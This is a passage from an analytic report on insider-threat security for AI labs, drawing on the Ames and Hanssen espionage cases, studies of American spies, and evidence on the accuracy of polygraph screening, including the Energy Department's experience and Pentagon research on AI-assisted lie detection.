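RAND's experts also disagreed about the caps on outgoing data. Some thought labs could impose them with little disruption, while others thought the caps would seriously harm legitimate work and still fail to stop a thief.

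Separating projects may hinder research more, because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. Dr. Chen can get an answer to her question, but she can't look at the recipe and notice that she should have asked a different one. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted generally agreed that protection against capable states had to be strong and would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether particular secrets justified the expense.

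Nobody has published a good measurement of how much separation slows a frontier lab. A sensible lab would probably reserve the strictest rules for methods that are very valuable and unlikely to be rediscovered soon.

### Fewer people to vet

Limiting access also makes vetting easier. At SL3, RAND recommends background checks for all employees, but extensive screening every six months for those who can reach the weights or other sensitive systems. If 1,000 people had such access, the lab would have to do 2,000 of these screenings a year. With 30 people, it would need only 60 and could do each one more carefully.

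The lab would have good reason to screen those 30 people closely, because a foreign intelligence service would focus on them too. If vetting and counterintelligence halved the chance of recruiting each one, the 3% in the earlier calculation would fall to about 1.5%. Nevo also proposes combining access controls with better screening, though for the broader reason that attackers so often get in through people.

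Limiting access does less to reduce vetting when a lab is protecting research secrets. In the earlier example of a lab with 3,000 employees, 50 people had custody of the weights, but 600 worked on training methods. Good interfaces could keep those 600 people away from the raw weights, so protecting the weights would not require vetting them as closely as the custodians. But they would still know the methods, and the lab would have to decide how closely to vet them to protect those.

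## Whether clearances catch trusted spies: Ames and Hanssen

A lab deciding how closely to vet its researchers needs to know how often close vetting catches anyone. Two of the best-documented American failures are Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen. Ames, a CIA officer, sold secrets to Moscow from 1985 until 1994. Hanssen, an FBI agent, did so from 1979 until 2001, with long gaps. Both had clearances, and both worked in counterintelligence, where part of their job was to guard against spies. Official reviewers later reconstructed which checks each man went through, what the checks turned up and what his employer did about it.

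### Aldrich Ames at the CIA

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) is the fullest public account of the first case. Ames had summer jobs at the CIA as a schoolboy and joined full time in 1962. In his entry polygraph, he admitted that he and a friend had "borrowed" a liquor store's delivery bicycle while drunk. He passed, and the background investigation found nothing against him in police or credit records, although police in Washington had arrested him for intoxication about a month before it ended. No investigation at that time could have found spying, because he first approached the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, in 1985.

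Evidence that Ames was unreliable built up, but few people saw all of it. CIA security officers had to help him home from a Christmas party in 1973, and wrote a memo for his security file that his supervisors apparently never saw. He left a briefcase of classified papers on a New York subway train and received only a verbal reprimand. In Mexico City, he was so drunk after a traffic accident that he couldn't recognise the embassy officer who came to help him. A supervisor there recommended that the CIA assess him for alcohol abuse. Ames had one session with a counsellor, who had not seen the security file.

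Nobody warned Ames's next managers about him. In 1983, they put him in charge of counterintelligence for Soviet operations, a job that let him learn about the CIA's Soviet agents around the world.

One check did lead to the right recommendation. Ames planned to marry Rosario Casas, a Colombian diplomat who had been a paid CIA source. She passed a polygraph and a background investigation, but counterintelligence staff advised moving Ames to a less sensitive job because he was marrying a foreign national. The head of operations agreed, but the CIA did not move him.

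In April 1985, worried about debts from his divorce, Ames offered the KGB information for $50,000. On 13 June he handed over documents that identified more than ten of the most important CIA and FBI sources on the Soviet Union. He had carried several pounds of paper out of headquarters in plastic bags, knowing that the CIA no longer inspected what employees took out. The Soviets executed ten of the agents he betrayed.

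The CIA gave Ames a routine polygraph in May 1986. He reacted when the examiner asked whether a foreign intelligence service had tried to recruit him. Ames explained that he worked against the Soviets and worried that they might approach him on his next posting, in Rome. The examiner accepted this, repeated the questions and passed him. FBI specialists who reviewed the charts in 1993 concluded that the examiner had never resolved the reaction. They also saw signs of deception on questions about giving away secrets.

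Ames returned from Rome in 1989 and paid $540,000 in cash for a house. From 1985 to 1993, he took home about $336,000 in salary and spent at least $1.4 million. He told people that his wife's family was rich. In November 1989, a colleague who knew her family better reported him, and the CIA gave the lead to its only investigator on the case.

The investigator found no mortgage on the house, and the Treasury told him about three large cash or currency transactions. He then left for two months of training, and nobody took over the inquiry. When he returned, his superiors gave him other leads. They had some reason to doubt that the money was significant, because he had recently spent a year investigating another employee who seemed too rich and found that the employee's spouse had inherited wealth.

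Ames's background reinvestigation in April 1991 was thorough. Colleagues described his spending, his drinking at lunch and the safe he left open. One said he wouldn't be surprised if Ames turned out to be a spy, then took it back. The security officer who reviewed these interviews saw no counterintelligence problem.

The investigators submitted their findings on the day Ames took his second polygraph since he began spying, but the polygraph examiners did not see the findings. Ames reacted to a question about hiding contacts with foreign nationals. The examiner stopped the test and called him back four days later, when a different examiner passed him. The first examiner noted that he was "not 100% convinced because of the money situation". Nobody had asked Ames detailed questions about his money, because the CIA wanted the test to seem routine.

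The CIA Inspector General blamed much of this on the decline of the agency's security staff and poor communication between its offices. Some current and former examiners thought Ames had little fear of getting caught because his two examiners had been too friendly. Passing the test made his investigators less suspicious, and after an officer in Bogotá wrongly reported that his wife's family was wealthy, they set the inquiry aside.

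### How the CIA and FBI found Ames

The CIA knew by the end of 1985 that it was losing agents at a disastrous rate, but it spent years considering explanations other than a spy in its ranks. Betrayal by Edward Lee Howard, a former CIA officer who had defected, could explain some of the losses. The KGB encouraged other theories, and in 1988 it had an officer tell the CIA that carelessness had exposed five of the agents.

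In 1991, two CIA officers and two FBI agents finally listed the 198 people with access to the lost cases and picked 29 for close attention. Ames was high on the list because of his access and his money. But they did not ask banks and credit card companies for his records until June 1992. That August they compared his deposits with his meetings with a Soviet diplomat, and the dates matched. The Senate committee pointed out that this information had been available since 1986.

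By October 1992 the team was fairly sure that Ames was the spy. The FBI formed another team in March 1993 to study the facts, and soon began an intensive investigation of him. The Los Angeles Times' *Russian Informant Credited With Unmasking CIA Spy* (1994) reports that a former Communist intelligence officer helped the FBI focus on Ames in May 1993. The first team already suspected him, so the informant seems to have confirmed what the bank records suggested. In September, agents found a note in his rubbish about a secret meeting. The FBI arrested Ames in February 1994, shortly before he was due to travel to Moscow.

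A colleague's tip and Ames's bank records therefore did more to catch him than vetting every five years did. But investigators could have used both much sooner, as more than four years passed between the tip and his arrest.

### Robert Hanssen at the FBI

Hanssen showed fewer of the usual signs. He had been a police officer and an accountant before he joined the FBI in January 1976, and his background investigation found no reason to think he would spy. He had six children, went to Mass every day and spoke strongly against communism. He had no drinking, drug or gambling problem. He first sold secrets to Soviet military intelligence in November 1979.

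The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003) attributes Hanssen's decision to spy mainly to traits he already had when he joined the FBI, including low self-esteem, a fascination with spying and a belief that he was above the law. In principle, a better entry assessment might have found these traits. But plenty of loyal people are insecure and have an interest in spying, so an assessor who rejected them all would lose many good recruits.

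The FBI never gave Hanssen a polygraph in his 25 years there. After Ames's arrest, managers in its national security division proposed random polygraphs for staff, but senior leaders refused, largely because they feared wrongly accusing people. The FBI also never asked Hanssen for a detailed statement of his finances. He put some of the KGB's cash in a savings account in his own name, at a bank a block from FBI headquarters.

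Hanssen had one background reinvestigation, in 1996, twenty years after he joined the FBI. The investigators did not interview him or see his personnel file, security file or credit reports. They mostly spoke to references he had supplied. They still found several warning signs, but nobody resolved them.

Hanssen's brother-in-law, Mark Wauck, was also an FBI agent. In 1990 he told a supervisor about $5,000 in unexplained cash that Hanssen's wife had found in a drawer, along with other things that worried him. The supervisor dismissed these concerns, and no rule required him to pass them on.

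Hanssen's use of the FBI's computers was probably the clearest evidence against him. He regularly searched its case files for his name, his address and the places where he exchanged packages with the Russians. In spring 1999 he came across the FBI's hunt for the spy and learned that it suspected someone else. The system could record who searched for what, but the FBI did not review those records unless someone had already made an allegation.

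William Webster, a former director of both the FBI and the CIA, led a separate commission on the FBI's security. The Senate committee had held him and other CIA leaders responsible for the slow search for Ames. Hanssen told the commission that any FBI clerk could have found useful material in the case system. In its report, *A Review of FBI Security Programs* (2002), the commission said the FBI put operations well ahead of security. It also found that managers had lifted many access restrictions after the attacks of September 2001 without properly consulting security staff.

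### The wrong man

The FBI spent years investigating an innocent CIA officer, Brian Kelley. It initially had grounds to look at him, but its investigators became so convinced of his guilt that they did not properly consider anyone else. The FBI sent the Justice Department a 70-page report that treated him as a major spy, even though some senior FBI managers privately doubted that he was. During the search for the spy, it never opened even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees. Kelley spent more than a year on enforced leave before the FBI cleared him.

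In the 1980s, after the Soviets arrested two KGB officers who secretly worked for the FBI, a bureau task force tried to find out who had known about them. Poor records made this harder, and the task force failed because too many people had seen files they did not need. Hanssen had betrayed both men in October 1985, a few months after Ames had.

The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General said only that the FBI "received information" identifying Hanssen in late 2000. David Wise, a journalist who wrote a book on the case, reported that the FBI paid about $7 million for a file from a former Russian intelligence officer. The file included a recording of the spy's voice and a plastic bag with his fingerprints. According to Wise, investigators expected to hear Kelley on the recording but recognised Hanssen's voice.

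The FBI then gave Hanssen a new job at headquarters, where agents could watch him more easily. They arrested him on 18 February 2001, two months before his mandatory retirement, after he left a package for the Russians in a park.

### Checks that failed and checks nobody made

The table separates the checks that each agency used from the ones it had available but did not use.

| Measure | Whether the agency applied it | What it showed | What the agency did |
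|---|---|---|---|
| **Ames** | | | |
| Entry investigation and polygraph, 1962 | Yes | A drunken prank | Hired him |
| Records of drinking and security lapses | In part | A long pattern, spread across several offices | Gave informal warnings, but no official reprimand in 31 years |
| Polygraph, 1986 | Yes | A reaction about recruitment by a foreign service | Accepted his explanation |
| Financial inquiry, from 1989 | Yes, with long interruptions | Large sums he could not have earned | Let it stall, then completed it in 1992 |
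| Background reinvestigation, 1991 | Yes | Unexplained wealth and carelessness | Left his clearance alone |
| Polygraph, 1991 | Yes | A reaction about foreign contacts, gone four days later | Passed him |
| Bag inspections at the exit | No | Nothing | Let him carry documents out |
| **Hanssen** | | | |
| Entry investigation, 1976 | Yes | No sign of likely espionage | Hired him |
| Background reinvestigation | Once, in 1996 | Several warning signs | Left them unresolved |
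| Polygraph | Never | Nothing | Rejected random testing in the 1990s |
| Financial disclosure | Never | Nothing | Had no programme until after his arrest |
| Review of computer searches | Not before he came under suspicion | Nothing, though the system held the evidence | Left him free to look for signs of suspicion |
| Relative's report, 1990 | Received | Unexplained cash | Ignored it |

The CIA used most of the standard checks on Ames, and several produced good evidence. Its main failure was how it handled the results. An examiner who had read the 1991 interviews could have asked him how he paid for his house, and a manager with the full record of his drinking might never have given him the Soviet job. A lab that copied the CIA's checks but kept the results in separate offices could make the same mistakes.

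The polygraph's failure is harder to excuse, since Ames passed it twice while he was spying. Better-prepared examiners might have caught him, but that can't be tested now. A wider problem is how often screening polygraphs are wrong about other people.

The FBI did not use polygraphs, financial disclosure or computer reviews on Hanssen, so his case provides little evidence of how well they work. After his arrest, he said that he would not have spied if he had thought the risk of detection was very great, and he named financial disclosure as the strongest deterrent. Ames said that he might not have started if he had known he would face a polygraph a year later.

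Neither statement deserves much weight, because both men were explaining themselves after their arrest and had reason to blame poor security. Hanssen also called spying an addiction. In 1993 he walked up to a Russian officer in a garage and introduced himself as an FBI agent, which suggests he was not carefully weighing the risk of detection.

### The reforms

Within months of Ames's arrest, Congress passed the intelligence authorisation act for 1995, which required the CIA and other agencies to tell the FBI immediately about signs that classified information may have reached a foreign power. It also gave investigators more access to the financial and travel records of federal employees who handle secrets. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Oversight Over Intelligence Activities* (1995) calls this the most significant counterintelligence legislation Congress had ever passed. An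 executive order in 1995 made consent to such financial checks a condition of access to classified information.

These powers address delays in the case, but they would have helped less with the CIA's failure to use powers it already had, such as its power to request Ames's bank records in 1989. The CIA's inspector general later recommended holding 23 current and former officials accountable. The agency's director, James Woolsey, reprimanded 11, seven of whom had already retired.

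After Hanssen's arrest, the FBI added a polygraph to its five-yearly reinvestigations. By June 2003 it had also started random polygraphs and created a Security Division, and it said a financial disclosure programme would begin within weeks. The Justice Department's inspector general made 21 recommendations, including a permanent unit to check whether someone had infiltrated the FBI. He also suggested stricter checks for employees with unusually broad access, similar to the graduated vetting some people propose for AI labs.

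The FBI was slower to improve its computer system. In 2003 it told the inspector general that fixing the old one made little sense because a replacement, the Virtual Case File, was coming. It abandoned the replacement in 2005. The government introduced continuous vetting much later.

### Americans who spied from 1947 to 2015

Ames and Hanssen are famous because they did so much damage, so they may not be typical. For *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017), Katherine Herbig, a researcher for the Defense Department, used public records to study 209 people involved in espionage or related offences. They include leakers, people who broke export laws and people who stole trade secrets, as well as spies who met foreign officers in secret.

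Most of the people in her study had held a security clearance, but a substantial minority had not. This does not mean that people with clearances are less trustworthy, because someone without a clearance usually has no classified information to sell.

Ames and Hanssen turned to spying after they gained access, which is more common among known spies than joining in order to spy. One important exception is Ana Montes, who agreed to work for Cuba before she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985 and then spied there for 16 years.

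The FBI caught some would-be spies when they offered secrets to an undercover agent. In other cases, a defector or a source inside a foreign service identified the spy. Relatives and colleagues exposed others. John Walker, a Navy communications specialist, sold codes to the Soviets for about 17 years before his former wife reported him. Jonathan Pollard, a Navy intelligence analyst, was arrested within weeks of a colleague seeing him leave work with classified material. Routine reinvestigations played a much less prominent part in the best-known cases.

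### The spies who never got in

All of this evidence comes from spies who were caught. It leaves out people who never applied because they expected to fail the vetting, foreign agents whom an agency rejected for other reasons without discovering that they were agents, and employees who considered selling secrets but decided the risk was too high. If clearances work well, these groups could be large.

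A historian who studied the arrests at two agencies might see the same number of failures even if one agency's vetting was excellent and the other's was useless. For example, if 100 foreign agents applied to the first agency and it turned away 95, it would employ five spies. The second agency would also employ five if only five foreign agents applied and it hired them all.

The government occasionally catches an agent before hiring him. Chinese intelligence officers paid Glenn Duffie Shriver, a young American, about $70,000 while he tried to get a job with the US government. He applied to the CIA in 2007 and lied about his contacts with the officers. In 2010 he pleaded guilty to conspiring to pass secrets to China and received a four-year prison sentence. His case shows that vetting can encounter a planted agent, but not how many others it has stopped or missed.

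The small number of known spies does not prove that clearances work. The 209 people Herbig counted average about three a year. In 2017, roughly four million people were eligible for access to classified information. If that number is a fair guide to earlier years, fewer than one in a million eligible people became a known spy in a typical year. But most of them knew nothing that a foreign service would pay much for, and the figure leaves out spies who were never caught.

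The rate among Ames's colleagues seems much higher. If only one of the 198 people on the investigators' list started spying in the nine years after 1985, the rate is about 0.06% per person per year, close to the illustrative 0.1% in the earlier calculation about access to model weights. That probably overstates the general rate, because investigators drew up the list only after a spy had struck. The two rates differ several hundredfold, and nobody can say where in that range an AI lab would fall.

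A fair test of clearances would compare similar people with similar access, some vetted and some not, and somehow count the spies nobody caught. No government is likely to run that experiment. A lab can learn from the Ames and Hanssen cases how a particular check failed, but not what share of spies a clearance system stops.

### A lab whose staff leave after a few years

Many AI researchers change employers after a few years, so a check every five years, like the ones Ames went through, would miss someone who left after three. Spies can also do their worst damage quickly. Ames gave up his most valuable names within two months of approaching the KGB, and Hanssen gave away some of his most damaging secrets within two months of resuming spying in 1985. Even a lab that rescreened its staff every year could discover a theft long after it happened.

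Edward Lee Howard is perhaps the closest comparison for a lab with high turnover. The CIA hired him in 1981 and told him about operations in Moscow to prepare him for a posting there. In 1983, he made damaging admissions during a polygraph examination, and the agency abruptly fired him. He grew bitter and sold what he remembered to the KGB. A lab faces the same danger if it dismisses a researcher over a worrying background check when the researcher already knows its secrets. It would do better to finish the check before sharing anything valuable, and to take care in how it treats people who leave.

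Some of the signs that exposed Ames would be weaker at a lab. He could not easily explain an expensive house and a new Jaguar on a government salary. A researcher with millions in company stock could hide similar payments for spying without changing how they live. Financial checks might still find debts or transfers from abroad, but a lab does not have the government's access to bank records.

The CIA also knew something was wrong because its agents were disappearing. A lab whose weights have been copied still has the originals, so it may notice nothing. A rival that suddenly produces a similar method might have stolen it or thought of it independently. Labs therefore have good reason to keep the kind of access records the FBI lacked, so that they can at least make a short list of suspects if they think there has been a leak.

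Labs should use such records carefully. In one CIA inquiry, an investigator looked at 90 people and found ten suspects, but reported "so many problem personalities" that nobody stood out. Labs employ many eccentric people who keep odd hours and dislike rules, and most of them are not spies. Kelley's case suggests that a lab should keep asking who else had access, even after its investigators think they have found the culprit.

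Labs can apply the lesson about colleagues more easily. The person who reported Ames and the brother-in-law who reported Hanssen both noticed money they couldn't explain. A lab can give its staff someone to tell, and make sure that person writes the report down and passes it to an investigator. But a lab can't buy a file from a Russian intelligence officer, so it would depend on the government to warn it if an employee appeared in one.

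## Whether polygraph screening would help

Aldrich Ames passed two polygraph tests while he was spying for Moscow, and Robert Hanssen never took one. Neither case shows how often the test would flag honest staff as deceptive. That rate matters a great deal to a lab because nearly everyone it tested would be honest.

### How a screening examination works

The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* explains that an examiner infers lies from how strongly a person reacts to some questions compared with others, because the polygraph's sensors do not detect lies themselves.

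The relevant questions cover what the agency wants to know, such as whether the person has passed secrets to a foreign government. The examiner mixes in comparison questions that should make an honest person uneasy. For example, the examiner might ask whether they have ever lied to someone who trusted them, since most people will say no without being sure that this is true. Alternatively, the examiner tells the person to answer a harmless question falsely. In theory, a spy will react more to the relevant questions and an honest person more to the comparison questions.

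On one common scale, the examiner scores each pair of reactions from −3 to +3, with a negative score if the reaction to the relevant question was stronger. The examiner does this for each sensor, repeats the questions several times and adds up the scores. A total well below zero is a fail, a total well above zero is a pass, and anything in between is inconclusive. An agency can make the test harder or easier to pass by moving the cut-offs.

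When investigators already know that something has happened, a polygraph examiner can ask a specific question like "Did you take the file home yesterday?", and the person knows whether they did. In a screening examination, there is no known incident to ask about, so the examiner has to ask something general, such as whether the person has ever revealed classified information to someone unauthorised. An honest employee may remember a careless remark, wonder whether it counts, and react.

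This ambiguity would probably be worse at an AI lab. Classified documents carry markings, but a researcher who has talked about training methods with a friend at another company may not know whether she gave away a secret, so she could feel that she was lying even if she answered truthfully.

### What the National Academies found

The fullest review of the evidence is the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), which the Energy Department commissioned when it was testing its nuclear weapons scientists. The council's committee found 57 studies good enough to estimate accuracy from, but did not think highly of them. Most of the relevant research fell below the standard that American science agencies normally require for funding.

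All 57 studies concerned specific incidents, mostly mock crimes that researchers had asked volunteers to commit. Only four resembled screening, because the examiner asked general questions after the incident. The committee found one field study that directly tested the accuracy of screening job applicants, and it was flawed.

The committee measured accuracy as the chance that a test would rate a randomly chosen liar as more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person, which is 0.5 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect test. The median was 0.86 in the laboratory studies and 0.89 in the field studies. The committee concluded that tests about specific incidents can tell lies from truth at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection", at least when the subjects have not been trained to beat them.

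It judged even these figures too high. A volunteer in a mock crime has little to lose, and the examiners in the field studies often knew the evidence in the case. Researchers also tend to rely on confessions to establish who was lying. Someone who fails a test is interrogated and may confess, which confirms the result, but a liar who passes usually goes home, so the mistake never appears in the data.

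Screening is almost certainly less accurate still, mainly because the questions are so general. *Polygraphs and Security* (1999), a study by senior scientists at the Sandia weapons laboratory, cites a Defense Department experiment that simulated screening. Accuracy ranged from 55.6% to 83.3%, even after the researchers left out inconclusive results.

The National Research Council also found some evidence that truthful people react like liars if they belong to a stigmatised group or think others believe they are guilty. A Chinese-born researcher who has read that people like her are a security risk might therefore react strongly to a question about foreign governments. The research does not show how often this would happen.

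A trained spy can try to beat the test with countermeasures, such as tensing muscles, controlling the breath or doing mental arithmetic during the comparison questions. This strengthens the reactions that the examiner expects from an honest person. Some of these methods have worked in laboratories, but nobody has established how well they work against an examiner who is looking for them. The committee asked federal agencies for any classified research on the subject and received none. Some examiners use seat pads that detect clenched muscles.

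Agents of a capable foreign service, whom a lab would most want to catch, are also the people most likely to learn countermeasures. Ana Montes, the Cuban agent at the Defense Intelligence Agency, passed a polygraph in 1994 after her handlers taught her how to beat it.

Research since the National Academies' 2003 review has not changed its conclusions much. In 2011 the American Polygraph Association, which represents examiners, reviewed the techniques it considers valid. Excluding inconclusive results, it estimated an accuracy of about 85% for examinations that cover several issues, as screening does. But much of that evidence also came from laboratory studies. William Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar, psychologists who have long criticised the polygraph, updated the National Academies' review in 2019. They found that the quality of the research had barely improved and that the 2003 conclusions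 still stood.

### One spy in every 200 failures

The National Research Council calculated the results of polygraphing 10,000 employees at a hypothetical agency, ten of them spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, which is higher than it thought screening could achieve. A "suspicious" cut-off fails people on weak signs of deception, while a "friendly" one fails them only on strong signs.

| | Suspicious cut-off | Friendly cut-off |
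|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Innocent people who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Innocent people who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |

The suspicious cut-off catches most of the spies, but investigators must find them among the 1,606 people it flags. The friendly cut-off flags only 41 people but misses eight of the ten spies. It classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but an agency could get 99.9% right by testing nobody and assuming that everyone was loyal.

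The same calculation works for a workforce of any size. If p is the share of employees who are spies, s is the share of spies who fail and f is the share of innocent people who fail, the chance that someone who fails is a spy is ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

If a lab has 5,000 employees and five are spies, the share of spies, p, is 0.001. With the suspicious cut-off, s is 0.8 and f is 0.16, so about four spies would fail, along with about 800 (16%) of the 4,995 innocent employees. The formula gives 0.0008 / (0.0008 + 0.15984), or about 0.005, so a person who failed would have roughly one chance in 200 of being a spy.

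Five spies is a guess, but the chance that someone who fails is a spy stays low over a wide range of guesses. With one spy among 5,000 people, the chance is about one in 1,000. With 50 spies, far more than most people would expect, it rises to only about one in 21. The Sandia scientists did a similar calculation for 5,000 employees, assuming 50 subversives and a test that was right 90% of the time. They found that almost 92% of the people who failed would be innocent.

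Retesting people who fail would help less than it seems. Even if the second test were independent of the first, only about one in 41 of those who failed both would be a spy. The tests probably wouldn't be independent, because someone who reacts to a question out of fear will probably react to it again. Doctors can follow a crude screening test with a more accurate one, but the committee found no more accurate follow-up test for spies.

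A pass provides little reassurance either. At the friendly cut-off, about one in 1,245 people who passed would be a spy, compared with one in 1,000 before anyone took the test. A lab that relaxed its other checks on people who had passed could easily end up less secure. The Energy Department once gave some staff interim clearances before finishing their background checks, partly because they had passed a polygraph. A lab might be tempted to do the same with a new researcher it wanted to start quickly.

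Polygraphs look more useful for a short list of suspects. By 1991, investigators looking for the spy in the CIA had picked out 29 people, including Ames. With the same error rates, one spy among 29 people would have had an 80% chance of failing, and about four or five innocent people would have failed too. Anyone who failed would have had about a 15% chance of being the spy. Failing would still be far from proof, but the test would have left about five people, few enough to investigate closely.

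### Admissions and deterrence

Defenders of screening argue that polygraphs can be very useful to an agency even if the charts are unreliable. Kyle McSlarrow, then deputy secretary of energy, made this case at a September 2003 hearing, recorded in the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *DOE Polygraph Program* (2003). He had read classified summaries of other agencies' experience and said that polygraphs had exposed applicants whom foreign governments had directed to seek jobs in American agencies. Existing employees, he said, had admitted to secret contacts with foreign intelligence officers, to giving them classified information, or to planning espionage. Agencies had used these admissions to break up some of these relationships before they went far.

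Stephen Fienberg, the statistician who chaired the National Academies' committee, told the same hearing that his committee had heard many such stories but never received written documentation it could check. The committee found no evidence that people admit more to a real polygraph than to a nonworking one they believe works. The admissions may therefore come from good interviewing and fear of the machine.

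The public record contains one strong example of polygraph screening helping to catch a spy. Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to Russia in 1994. During routine polygraphs in late 1995, he reacted to questions about hidden contact with foreign intelligence services, and an examiner noticed him taking deep breaths on the comparison questions. The polygraph was not enough to convict him, but it gave investigators a reason to look into him. They found that he had deposited unexplained money after trips abroad, and the FBI arrested him in November 1996.

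Admissions can also be false. In the 1940s, the Atomic Energy Commission, a predecessor of the Energy Department, began screening staff at Oak Ridge, where the government enriched uranium for the first atomic bomb. Leonarde Keeler, one of the polygraph's inventors, got nine people to admit that they had stolen material. According to Fienberg, a closer review found that they had stolen nothing.

Deterrence is harder to assess because someone who expects a polygraph may decide not to apply for a job or contact a foreign officer, and nobody will know. Ames's claim after his arrest that a polygraph might have deterred him is weak evidence. Members of Fienberg's committee disagreed about whether the polygraph deters anyone, and McSlarrow conceded that he had no scientific evidence that it does. A 2006 joint report by the National Science Foundation and the White House science office, however,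 listed deterrence among the polygraph's benefits.

Deterrence depends on people believing the polygraph works. The Sandia scientists thought laboratory staff, many with graduate degrees in physical sciences, would be hard to convince. AI researchers may be even harder to convince, since they work with error rates and rare events every day and could do the calculation about one spy in 200 themselves.

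McSlarrow also argued that a polygraph should be one source of information among several. He compared a failed test to an anonymous tip, which investigators neither ignore nor treat as proof. Fienberg replied that an anonymous tip would not normally set off the kind of full investigation McSlarrow had in mind.

The comparison with a tip is reasonable, and the earlier error rates show roughly how much weight to give a result. A spy is five times as likely to fail as an innocent person (0.8 divided by 0.16), so a failure multiplies the odds that someone is a spy by five. Suppose a lab finds that an engineer has unexplained foreign income, and its investigators think there is a 10% chance that he is a spy. If he fails a polygraph, that rises to about 36%. If he passes, it falls to about 3%, and they may well drop a case they should have kept open, as the CIA did after Ames passed in 1991.

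This calculation assumes that the polygraph gives investigators new information. The National Research Council found essentially no evidence on how much a polygraph adds to other checks. If an examiner has heard about the engineer's money before reading the charts, the failed test may partly reflect the suspicion the money had already raised.

### The weapons scientists

In 1998 American intelligence found signs that China had stolen nuclear weapons secrets, and investigators suspected Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born American scientist at Los Alamos. An Energy Department contractor gave him a polygraph that December and passed him. FBI specialists later disputed the contractor's reading of the charts, and an FBI examiner failed him in February 1999. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, but they indicted him on 59 counts of mishandling secrets, and he pleaded guilty to one.

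The affair led the department to start its own screening programme in March 1999, and for the next seven years the department and Congress argued about how many people it should cover. The figures in the table come mainly from the Congressional Research Service. Most show how many people the rules covered, rather than how many the department tested.

| Date | Decision | People covered |
|---|---|---|
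| March 1999 | The department begins screening people in high-risk programmes | About 800 |
| August 1999 | It proposes adding contractors with access to its most sensitive secrets | 3,000 |
| Autumn 1999 | Congress makes screening compulsory and widens it | 13,000 |
| December 1999 | Energy Secretary Bill Richardson says a smaller programme would be enough | About 800 |
| 2000 | Congress adds people with access to compartmented intelligence | More than 20,000, by a later estimate |
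| September 2003 | McSlarrow recommends screening only those with the most sensitive access | About 4,500, plus random tests among 6,000 |
| October 2006 | The department ends general screening | 2,000 to 2,500 tests expected in 2006–07 |

The scientists objected to the tests from the start. The Associated Press' *Nuclear Lab Polygraph Quotas Are Cut Sharply* (October 1999) reported that Richardson, under pressure from scientists and members of Congress, had cut the number of people to be tested at the three weapons laboratories from more than 5,000 to about 1,000. The same month, Sandia's senior scientists published their study, warning that the tests would drive away talented people and that a false accusation could harm someone's career even if investigators later cleared them.

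They also noticed that the department expected only about 2% of people to fail. An agency can keep failures that low only by using a friendly cut-off, which lets most spies pass. McSlarrow later confirmed that the department's failure rate was far below the 16% in the National Academies' table. He said this to reassure people about false alarms, but a rate that low also meant that the department should not have expected to catch many spies.

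*Polygraph Policy*, an index kept by the Federation of American Scientists, includes a Los Alamos employee's description of the 1999 rule as "a fearful and Orwellian document". A panel that reviewed the laboratories for the House Intelligence Committee in 2000 found staff attitudes toward the polygraph "very negative", ranging from the cautious and rational to the emotional and irrational. It thought scientists were a special problem because they are used to precise and reliable methods, and the polygraph is neither. The panel still considered the polygraph an essential part of counterintelligence.

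Nobody seems to have measured how many scientists the laboratories lost because of the programme. Pete Domenici, a senator from New Mexico, where two of the laboratories have their headquarters, said that many employees had told him they might leave national security work. Laboratory managers also worried about morale and recruitment. McSlarrow knew of a couple of people who had moved to other jobs within the nuclear complex to avoid the test, but he did not think the quality of the workforce had fallen. Both accounts may be right, since the managers and the senator were mostly describing what they feared would happen.

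The Atomic Energy Commission's polygraph programme grew to cover more than 5,000 people at Oak Ridge, according to Fienberg. The commission ended it in 1953 because false accusations were harming morale, recruitment and public relations.

In April 2003, six months after the National Academies released its study, the Energy Department proposed to keep the polygraph programme unchanged, citing the war in Iraq and the threat of terrorism. McSlarrow announced a narrower plan in September. Jeff Bingaman, New Mexico's other senator, pointed out that by the committee's figures, testing about 5,000 people would still produce some 800 false alarms. He could not see why a test too unreliable for 20,000 people was acceptable for 5,000.

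The department eventually went further. Under the Department of Energy's *Counterintelligence Evaluation Regulations* (2006), people in high-risk jobs have a counterintelligence evaluation before they start and every five years afterwards, but it begins with a review of their files and normally involves no polygraph. The department requires a polygraph in only five situations:

- the evaluation raises a concern about foreign ties that warrants one;
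- the employee will work on another agency's activities, and that agency requires it;
- the employee is moving to another agency that asks for it;
- the department selects the employee for a random evaluation;
- the department is investigating a specific incident.

Nobody can lose a job or access to secrets solely because of a polygraph result. The department kept random tests because the National Academies' committee thought they would probably be a stronger deterrent than tests at fixed intervals. The department also said it could not abolish polygraphs because Congress had ordered it to run a polygraph programme.

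An AI lab should expect at least as much trouble from polygraph screening as the weapons labs had. The weapons scientists had already accepted clearances, searches and limits on what they could publish, and many still objected to the polygraph. They also had few other places to design warheads, while an AI researcher who dislikes the test can often move to a competitor. The department's final rule is the more useful model, because it mostly reserves the test for cases where there is already a specific concern.

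### Can AI improve the test?

The Pentagon is trying to modernise the polygraph through a $31 million project called Polygraph+ or Polygraph Next (Sternstein, 2026, *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?*). Budget documents for 2027 list AI scoring algorithms, "decision aids", thermal cameras that detect changes in blood flow, and other contactless sensors.

Researchers on related work had more ambitious ideas. Slides that Sternstein obtained through a records request describe efforts since 2019 to detect deception in speech and text. The Air Force trained an early model on material from sites including Twitter and Reddit. A flowchart from May 2025 shows a computer-generated interviewer questioning an applicant while AI models judge the applicant's emotional state from their words, voice and face. A human investigator watches and types in questions.

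It is unclear how much of this the Pentagon still plans to use. In July 2026 an official told Sternstein that AI would make the analysis more objective and support human investigators. But on 30 September, after she asked about critics' concerns, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency said its active research did not include generative AI, large language models, or analysis of faces or voices. It did not say whether it was still developing other models to find deceptive patterns in language, and it declined to explain the decision.

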